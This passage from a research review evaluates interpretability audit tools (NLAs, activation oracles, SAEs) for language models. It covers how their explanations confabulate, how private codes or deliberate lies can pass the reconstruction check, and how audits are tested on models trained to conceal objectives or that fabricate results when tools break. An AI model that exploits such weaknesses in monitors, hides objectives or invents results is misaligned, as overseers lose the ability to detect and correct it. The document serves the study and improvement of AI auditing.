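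Those experiments used small models and older methods. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE on a harder task, predicting how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits its prompt. Their automated pipeline looked for odd behaviour in responses to prompts that came mostly from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the pipeline renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses, so the original names had been misleading it.

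A second language model, the predictor, then received a transcript and a proposed edit. It estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It did this once with the transcript alone and once with up to five calls to one of the tools. The researchers already had the answers, because they had run every edit. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

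| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model and when they allowed more calls or more tokens per call. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

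The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Access to the NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on about one claim in eight, usually to "this edit won't matter". This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The edited part of the prompt and the behaviour usually both appeared in the NLA's explanations, but a causal link between them appeared for only three of the 479 effective edits that the researchers examined.

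Some explanations were plausible but misleading. Gemma once filled in "xqc" as the name of a Twitch channel that the user hadn't specified, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that removing the default would make no difference.

This result seems to conflict with the success of the same kinds of tool on model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools succeed there because training a secret into a model leaves traces in its activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part was responsible. If they are right, success on model organisms may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

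The experiment has limits too. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict from activations, so even a perfect tool might have gained little. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. The questions were about causes that anyone could check by editing the prompt, while auditors most want help with beliefs they can't check. Karvonen and colleagues count their result as negative evidence about those harder cases, but it is fairly weak evidence because a tool could be bad at identifying causes and still report correctly that a model suspects it is being tested.

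### Making the comparison fair

The outcome of a text-only control depends on who reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than when it read the document. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen was in either case. The NLA therefore passes the control when Qwen reads the text, but not when Opus does. The Qwen comparison suggests that the NLA brings out information Qwen has but can't report when asked. However, an auditor who can use Opus doesn't need the NLA for this task. A developer should report both comparisons, and should base any claim that auditors need the tool on the one with the stronger reader.

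Careless comparisons can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tested whether the original activation oracle could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. It answered "No" to nearly everything, yet it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct.

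The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It matched a model that had read the whole text once it had activations from about 20 tokens. Comparing a tool given one activation with a model given the entire transcript therefore reveals little about the tool.

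Training scores need a text-only comparison too. One experimental NLA takes activations from 12 consecutive tokens and accounts for about 80% of the variation in the activation it has to rebuild. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of text, without an explanation, and it accounted for 64%. A tool that only copied out the last few words could therefore get most of the score. This NLA quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text.

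Bauer and colleagues include a control in their test suite that takes the same tokens from two different contexts, so the nearby words are identical but the activations differ, and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. An oracle that only recovers those words will give the same answer both times. If the answer changes, the oracle is using more than those words, but the extra information could still be text from earlier in the context, and both answers could be wrong.

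### Giving the target model random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool can't discover learned concepts inside it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this to check a popular interpretability score for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The score measures how accurately a language model can judge where a feature is active from the feature's machine-written description.

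The researchers trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A useful score should fall sharply on the random copies, but in the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The score does have some sensitivity, because it dropped to nearly chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

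SAEs probably do well on models with random weights because the activations still preserve much of the text's structure. The same word produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they reveal nothing the model has learned. Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a simple measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if the features there were more abstract, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens.

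The interpretability score failed this control, so a developer can't use a high score alone as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much better structure from trained models than from random ones. Even a score that passed this control would show only that training matters on average, and a given feature could still have the wrong description.

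The same control would work for an NLA. The developer would have to train a new verbalizer and reconstructor on the random model, because its activations would be unlike any the old pair was trained on. If the new pair reconstructed the random model's activations nearly as well as the old pair reconstructed the target's, a good reconstruction score would be little evidence about the target's learned concepts.

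### Randomising part of the tool

Researchers can also leave the target model unchanged and limit what the tool can learn. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, and the second had an encoder fixed at random. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. If the usual benchmarks measure what an SAE has learned, a normal SAE should easily score higher than all three.

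The normal SAE scored only slightly higher than the best handicapped version on two of the three benchmarks. The scores were 0.90 and 0.87 on interpretability, and 0.72 and 0.69 on probing, which tests how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. The handicapped version scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.72, on editing, in which researchers change feature values to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there.

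These figures somewhat overstate how well the handicapped versions did, because they take the best one for each benchmark. The 0.69 on probing came from the fixed decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has a learned component 0.6 times its full length. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

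Training does help, since the normal SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and several layers. But the margins are small enough that a good benchmark score is poor evidence of what an SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an SAE with tens of thousands of features will have some that match a concept by chance.

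They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the right answers were known. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, and some directions appeared far more often than others. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and checked how many of the directions each had found. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, but on real activations its handicapped versions again performed nearly as well as the normal one.

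Almost all the directions the SAEs found were common, which should worry auditors because they are often looking for something rare. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A new design that clearly beat the handicapped versions would have better evidence for it, though its features could still be mislabeled.

### When matching a text-only model is good enough

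A tool that only matches a text-only model may still be useful, depending on what the auditor would do without it.

One version of the reply is that transcripts are long. An AI agent can produce far more text in a day than a person could read, so a tool that flags the important passages would save time even if it found nothing that a careful reader would miss. But the usual alternative is to have another language model read the transcript, so the tool has to use less compute than that model. A probe uses far less, since it only computes a weighted sum of numbers the target has already produced. An NLA writes a whole passage for every activation, and Bazzani and Mossing consider this too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. They are experimenting with averaging activations over many tokens to reduce it. Until that works well, the argument from length favours probes much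 more than NLAs.

Another version is that the model's own report can't be trusted. An oracle that is only as accurate as an honest target's direct answers adds nothing while the target is honest, but it could be very valuable if the target started to lie. The oracle would have to stay accurate when the target is hiding something, which developers can test on models trained to conceal. It would also have to be more accurate than an independent model reading the same text, because otherwise the auditor could ask that model and ignore the target's account. In the prompt-editing experiment, the transcript-only predictors were independent of Gemma, so distrust of Gemma doesn't justify using the tools there.

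Some auditors want to know about the activations themselves. Bauer and colleagues note that an oracle that only matched a text-only model on every task could still help researchers find out whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information, and might also help in auditing different models. They concede that it would be no more useful for monitoring than the text-only model.

Developers also defend these tools as a source of leads. For example, the NLA's mention of a Russian speaker led researchers to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the NLA had been necessary by describing the odd behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asking for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Results were similar or better for three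 other published NLA discoveries. However, the test covered only four cases, and somebody first had to notice and describe the behaviour. An NLA that scans thousands of transcripts might find behaviour nobody had noticed, which Karvonen and colleagues accept as a real use that they didn't test.

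## Explanations that pass the training objective and are still false

A tool can read the activations and still describe them wrongly. In an NLA, this happens because false text can also satisfy the training objective.

### How developers train an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale each activation, h, to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. They prompt it to describe a vector. The prompt contains one special token, and the activation replaces the numbers that normally represent that token. The verbalizer then generates an explanation, z, one token at a time.

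The reconstructor, AR, is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads z and outputs its best guess at the activation, AR(z). Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two activations, and E for the average over many activations and explanations. Because the raw loss is hard to interpret, researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

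FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7.

Training from plain copies of the target didn't work well, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude was given only the text, so its answers were guesses about what the target was computing.

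The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations that give better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

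### What the loss leaves out

The explanation z affects the loss only through the reconstruction AR(z). Suppose an NLA correctly writes "forest" for texts about forests and "market" for texts about markets. If the verbalizer swapped the two words and the reconstructor swapped them back in its input, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would the loss, but the explanations would be false. The same argument applies to any reversible substitution, including one that turns the whole text into gibberish.

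Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the warm start and the penalty keep the text in fluent English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE went up.

The warm start doesn't guarantee true explanations, however. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with Claude's normal descriptions and one with deliberately false descriptions, also written by Claude. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the NLA trained on false descriptions had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning,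 the gap had almost closed, with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70. Yet only 0.7% of the claims made by the NLA trained on false descriptions fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

Part of the reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything false. Another NLA, warm-started on only the paragraph about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score, which would leave the rest of the explanation almost unconstrained.

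Reinforcement learning does remove some irrelevant text. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence repeated in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and uses up space, which is limited. But a false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not push the verbalizer to remove it.

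*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) shows that the loss can also fail to reward a true statement. For an activation h and a guess u, both of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2h·u. Its average over all the activations that an explanation could describe is 2 − 2μ·u, where μ is the mean of those activations. The best guess points in the direction of μ and leaves a loss of 2 − 2‖μ‖, so adding a true statement to the explanation lowers the best possible loss only if it makes μ longer.

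If activations are equally likely to point north, south, east or west, an explanation that correctly narrows this to "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

### Private codes

The most alarming way to exploit this freedom would be a private code, in which the verbalizer's wording carries information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader can't see. One test is to change the wording, keep the meaning and see whether reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more,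 but those changes also remove information. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a private code.

Outside tests of the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B point the same way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* measured how well its reconstructor did with altered explanations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
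|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* had a model from outside the pair rewrite the explanations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of a different activation did. Paraphrasing would have disrupted a code based on particular wordings much more. However, about one rewrite in twenty moved the reconstruction more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

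Yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also reports private codes in all five of its standard training runs on small synthetic models. These models had eight layers and were trained only on template stories, so the correct content was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation said she was at the market with a mirror, and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another false word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was relying on both. Changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01.

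To test whether these false words worked only for this pair, the study replaced the first reconstructor with a second one trained without any of the pair's explanations. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the new one. True claims that had affected reconstruction before still did, which suggests that the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

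The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In both, paraphrasing does little harm to the released NLA, and the codes appeared in tiny models with a vocabulary of a few dozen story elements. But the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have missed such a code. If "market" stands for "forest", a careful paraphrase still mentions a market, and a French translation mentions a *marché*. A reconstructor that can process both languages could decode either. Rewording can expose a code that depends on the choice or order of words, but it may leave intact a false statement that consistently stands for a true one. Detecting such a statement requires cases with known content and an independent reconstructor.

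Some evidence suggests the same pattern occurs outside the template stories. For the small language model Pythia-160M, reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer stated, although only 6% were true. It is not yet known whether large NLAs contain such codes, and paraphrase tests alone can't determine this.

### Copying the input

A verbalizer could also score well by repeating the text that produced the activation. Researchers can check for this by counting how many consecutive tokens an explanation shares with the source text, or by giving the reconstructor the source text and comparing the scores.

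Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, but that copying doesn't dominate. They also note that explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce the longer texts in full. This limit only modestly protects against copying, because an explanation could get much of the score by copying the last few words, as with the NLA that reads 12 activations at once. The standard NLA that Bazzani and Mossing trained, which reads one activation, quoted only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average.

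In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the released Qwen reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the original text instead of the explanation, so copying doesn't seem to explain the released NLA's score of 0.84. But this reconstructor was trained on explanations. One trained on raw text could score much higher, so further training might still push a pair towards copying.

### Plausible invention

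Invented details are by far the most common fault in published NLAs. According to figures that Zhang and Turner quote, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

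On open models, unsupported claims seem to become more common during training. Zhang and Turner found that the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This measure is harsher than a count of false claims, because it includes anything the text neither states nor implies. The studies also used different target models, training data and judges, so nobody yet knows why the rate was flat for Claude but rose for open models. Developers can't assume that a new NLA will follow either pattern.

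One example shows that a false explanation can still be informative. According to the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation variously gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the explanation correctly indicates that the text is revealing someone's real name, and two of the surnames end in "-ell", as Grizzell does.

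This helps explain how about 93% of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA's claims could be unsupported or contradicted, yet a judge model that read only its explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 98% of the time. An auditor can learn very little from good performance on such a task about whether individual claims are true.

Some of the details may be missing from the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that linear probes recovered the general subject about three times as well as specific facts. A nonlinear tool might recover more, so the probe results don't prove that the facts are absent. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to include specifics, so when the activation doesn't contain the right name, the verbalizer probably supplies a likely one.

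There is some disagreement about how much the invented details help reconstruction. A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, describes replacing every name, number and quotation in an NLA's explanations with another of the same kind. This lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. Since about 90% of the specific claims were false, the post concludes that false details carry most of the information. But the experiment replaced true and false details together, and the true ones may include quotations of the last few words, which the reconstructor relies on heavily.

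Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from the explanations. Deleting true claims affected the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, and then unrelated false claims. This suggests that a claim is more likely to be false if deleting it hardly changes the reconstruction. The pattern holds only on average, however, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims.

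Their advice to give more weight to repeated claims is also based on a test. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. A systematic error could still recur, because activations at neighbouring tokens share much of their content.

### Telling activations apart and telling truth from falsehood

The reconstruction score is better suited to working out which of several activations an explanation belongs to (identification) than to telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one (discrimination). Training rewards an explanation when its activation can be reconstructed from it, but never compares two explanations of the same activation.

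*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested both tasks on 40 real conversations, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, the researcher compared the NLA's own explanation, which he treated as true, with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each candidate into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closer to the real one won the comparison.

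The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. The researcher then compared it with near-copies that had a single claim changed, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, from 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. Changing two or four claims made little difference, and the original won between 56% and 64% of the time.

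The reconstructor typically missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one claim in the explanation increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalised harmless rewording about 30 times as heavily as changing a claim.

The experiment covered one released checkpoint, and the claims it tested were all about the conversation, so an auditor could check them by reading it. The score might work better or worse on claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

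A more serious problem is that the test assumes the original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support most claims from the released NLA for this Qwen model. In many of the pairs, both explanations may have been false, so even a perfect judge would have had no right answer to choose. The 60.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the score separates true explanations from false ones. It is better evidence that the score barely changes when one claim is changed.

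*Train the Model, Not the Reader* supports that narrower conclusion. The researcher changed 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. But a developer who used the reconstruction score to filter out false claims would catch few of them. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, replacing a true word with the false word that best preserved the score avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word, so someone could quite easily slip a deliberate lie past this check.

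### Rewarding true claims

The training loss doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so an obvious remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished 500 steps of ordinary training and trained them for 50 more with an added accuracy reward. The reward came from Claude Opus 4.8, which read the source text and four sampled continuations, then scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the target's activations.

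Penalising false claims throughout training instead made the explanations vague. For a source text that described a music release and listed genres, the ordinary NLA wrote "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the NLA with the penalty wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context". The first description may be wrong about Washington, but an auditor can check it. The second makes few false claims because it makes few definite claims. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase largely avoided this problem, partly because the judge gave almost no credit for statements too vague to be informative.

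*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* uses a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in an explanation that appear word for word in the source. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The result is encouraging, but a verbalizer can raise the share by leaving out names it would probably get wrong, and the name "Jake" counts as correct even if the explanation says something false about him. The result also comes from a single model.

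Both rewards cover only claims that a judge or a program can check against text. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward. Training the NLA to describe the text accurately might make it more careful in general. Or it might remove the visible mistakes that make auditors sceptical, while leaving claims about beliefs as unreliable as before. We can't tell which has happened from the improvement in checkable accuracy.

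Lek and colleagues kept truth out of the reward and changed the reconstruction task. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a noisy version of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. In the compass example, a noisy signal might leave both east and north possible. The explanation "east or west" then settles the matter, so the verbalizer gets credit for information that the ordinary loss ignores. The explanations remained about as useful as before, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower on all three models:

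| Target model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

Most claims still failed the check, and the new reward doesn't require truth either.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction. The reward went up, but mainly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences. An independent count of such claims showed no improvement. The paper favors training the target model itself, so that chosen facts stay easy for a linear probe to read. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words in explanations rose from 6% to 44%. But the method covers only facts the developer chose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without it. It also can't help an auditor examining a finished model.

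### When more training makes the tool worse

A better reconstruction score does not always make an NLA more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their evaluations over 500 steps in 12 training runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing the secret word in Taboo models and at reporting added concepts, but other scores stopped improving or fell.

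One of the scores that fell measured whether explanations revealed the historical period of a text. Another measured whether they mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without showing any working. Reconstruction kept improving while these scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that explanations have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor gradually replace details that would help an auditor.

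FVE is also an unreliable way to compare different NLAs. Among the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five evaluations. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but a developer who picked the NLA with the highest FVE would have rejected the Opus 4.6 NLA. Even for a single NLA, the best point to stop training depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

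## Stating the claim and building cases with known answers

To find out how often an NLA's explanations are wrong, a developer has to run it on cases where the answer is already known, because its reconstruction score doesn't measure this. Such cases are scarce, and the developer has to write down exactly what the NLA is supposed to detect before choosing suitable ones.

### The written claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, advise anyone evaluating an AI system to ask whether their claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook. A construct is something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, that they can measure only indirectly. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. For example, solving olympiad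 problems is decent evidence that a system can answer the textbook questions but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

"This NLA detects deception" is a claim about a construct. A developer could replace it with a narrower claim, closer to a criterion: when the target invents a licence number because a lookup tool has failed, the NLA's explanations at that number describe it as made up. Researchers can test this claim with a broken lookup tool.

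A testable claim defines the property precisely enough for two people to agree on which cases have it. It also specifies the target models, the layer and the tokens the tool reads, and which outputs count as positive and which as "cannot tell". Defining "cannot tell" matters because a tool can look more accurate by declining to answer hard cases, so its accuracy and the share of cases it answers are each misleading alone. On the Taboo models, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and accepted an answer only when at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the items.

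The tool's operating range is the conditions under which researchers have measured its error rates, including the target model, layer, kind of text and settings. A claim shouldn't extend beyond that range without further evidence. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to work well on differently fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they didn't study this carefully. A developer who wants to rely on this should include several fine-tuned versions in the test.

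### An example: flagging concealed objectives

Suppose a developer sells an NLA-based pipeline for finding models with a concealed objective. The developer claims in writing that, among fine-tuned versions of one open model with 27 billion parameters, the pipeline flags any version that consistently pursues an aim it denies when asked.

The pipeline gives the model 100 fixed prompts in English. For each prompt, the NLA explains one activation, taken just before the middle layer at the token that opens the model's turn. A judge model then looks for explanations that describe an aim other than helping with the request. If at least five explanations describe the same aim, the pipeline flags the model. Two to four count as "cannot tell", and fewer than two count as a negative result. Each model therefore gives one result, however much text the NLA writes.

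The developer tests the pipeline on 60 models trained to have a concealed objective and on 120 controls, two matched to each model. The 60 models cover 20 objectives, with a separate model for each of three training methods. The first control receives the same kind and amount of training without the objective. This includes practice in answering questions about hidden aims, which it can truthfully deny having. The second control pursues the same objective as the model but admits it when asked.

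If the pipeline flags a control that admits its objective, that counts as a false positive under the written claim, even if the NLA described the objective correctly. A developer who would rather count it as a success has to change the claim before running the test.

### Facts in the text and concepts added to activations

The easiest known answers to obtain are facts in the text the target has read. Bazzani and Mossing took 1,000 web pages and chatbot conversations, generated one explanation for each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims about the text, claims about what would come next, and claims nobody could check. They scored accuracy only on the claims about the text. Such tests take little effort, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with access to the text would probably score highly on their own versions. They use the scores to compare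 NLAs with each other, and say that the scores don't show whether NLAs are uniquely useful.

Researchers can also create cases with known answers by adding a concept directly to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing built a vector for each of their 58 concepts from 64 pairs of passages and added it at layer 12 while Qwen3-8B read unrelated documents. They dropped one concept, xylophones, because adding its vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. Otherwise, the NLA would have been marked wrong for correctly not mentioning them. The same documents without the added vector can serve as negative cases.

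Adding a concept vector to a model's activations only crudely imitates a thought. A model with an added "deception" vector, for example, isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. The vectors were also as long as a typical activation at that layer, so the signal may have been much stronger than anything Qwen produces on its own. The concepts appeared more reliably in the NLA's output for layers 12 and 18 than for layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

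### What a model knows but doesn't report

Secret-word models come closer to an audit, because the target withholds something. Bazzani and Mossing ran their NLAs on 20 of these models, with 100 prompts each, and counted a success if any of a judge's three guesses matched the secret. The models also serve as controls for one another. For example, it is a false positive if the NLA reports "moon" for a model whose secret is "ship". But each secret is a single common word that stays the same in every conversation, and the model needs it constantly to give hints, whereas a concealed objective might affect only a few conversations in a thousand.

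Bazzani and Mossing test latent knowledge using facts that help a model predict text but that it can't, or won't, report well when asked, so nobody has to implant a secret. The known answers come from the labels on 901 posts by bloggers in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by speakers of nine native languages. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, and the NLA's explanations helped it more than the document did with almost all of those wordings.

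We know these labels are correct for the writer, but not whether Qwen inferred them. If an explanation gives the wrong age group, the NLA may have misread the activation, or Qwen may never have worked out the author's age. The second possibility is quite plausible, because even Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging age than period or native language.

The tests also depend on the target being weak. The three facts would not be latent knowledge for a model like Opus 4.8, which can infer them much better from the text. Bazzani and Mossing expect the tests to work for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. For a stronger target, a developer would have to find other facts that the model uses but can't report, and there are presumably fewer of these as models improve.

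### Errors with a known cause

The hint test places a misleading mark beside a wrong option to establish whether the mark caused a model's mistake. Qwen answered each question five times with the mark and five times without it, and the researchers dropped questions on which it was inconsistent. They kept 438 questions on which the mark had caused the error and 438 on which Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. They matched the two sets for difficulty so that a judge couldn't succeed just by recognising hard questions.

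Dropping the inconsistent questions makes the labels reliable, but it also removes cases in which a hint changed the odds only slightly, and real influences may often be that slight. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the NLA's design raised its score on this test.

The researchers also built cases in which Qwen might lie. In 62 clerical tasks, Qwen had to find an identifier, a citation or the status of something, but the tool it needed was broken. The researchers kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information without saying so. A judge model rated how clearly each NLA explanation indicated a fabrication, from 0 to 10, and ratings of 7 or more counted as positive. The false positive rate was about 1% on transcripts without a fabrication. On transcripts with one, the results varied so much between NLAs trained with different random seeds that the researchers didn't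 use this test to compare designs.

Here we know that the information was invented, but not whether Qwen represented it as invented while writing it. Explanations such as "mock license records" are good evidence that the NLA works if they appear in fabricated passages and almost never elsewhere. If they are absent, the NLA may have failed, or Qwen may have written something plausible without representing it as false.

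Both tests can be used on any model that sometimes follows misleading hints or invents results in these situations. A stronger model may make these errors only rarely, so the developer would have to search for unusual scenarios that still produce them. Errors found that way could differ from the ones the model makes in ordinary use.

### A visible marker for a hidden belief

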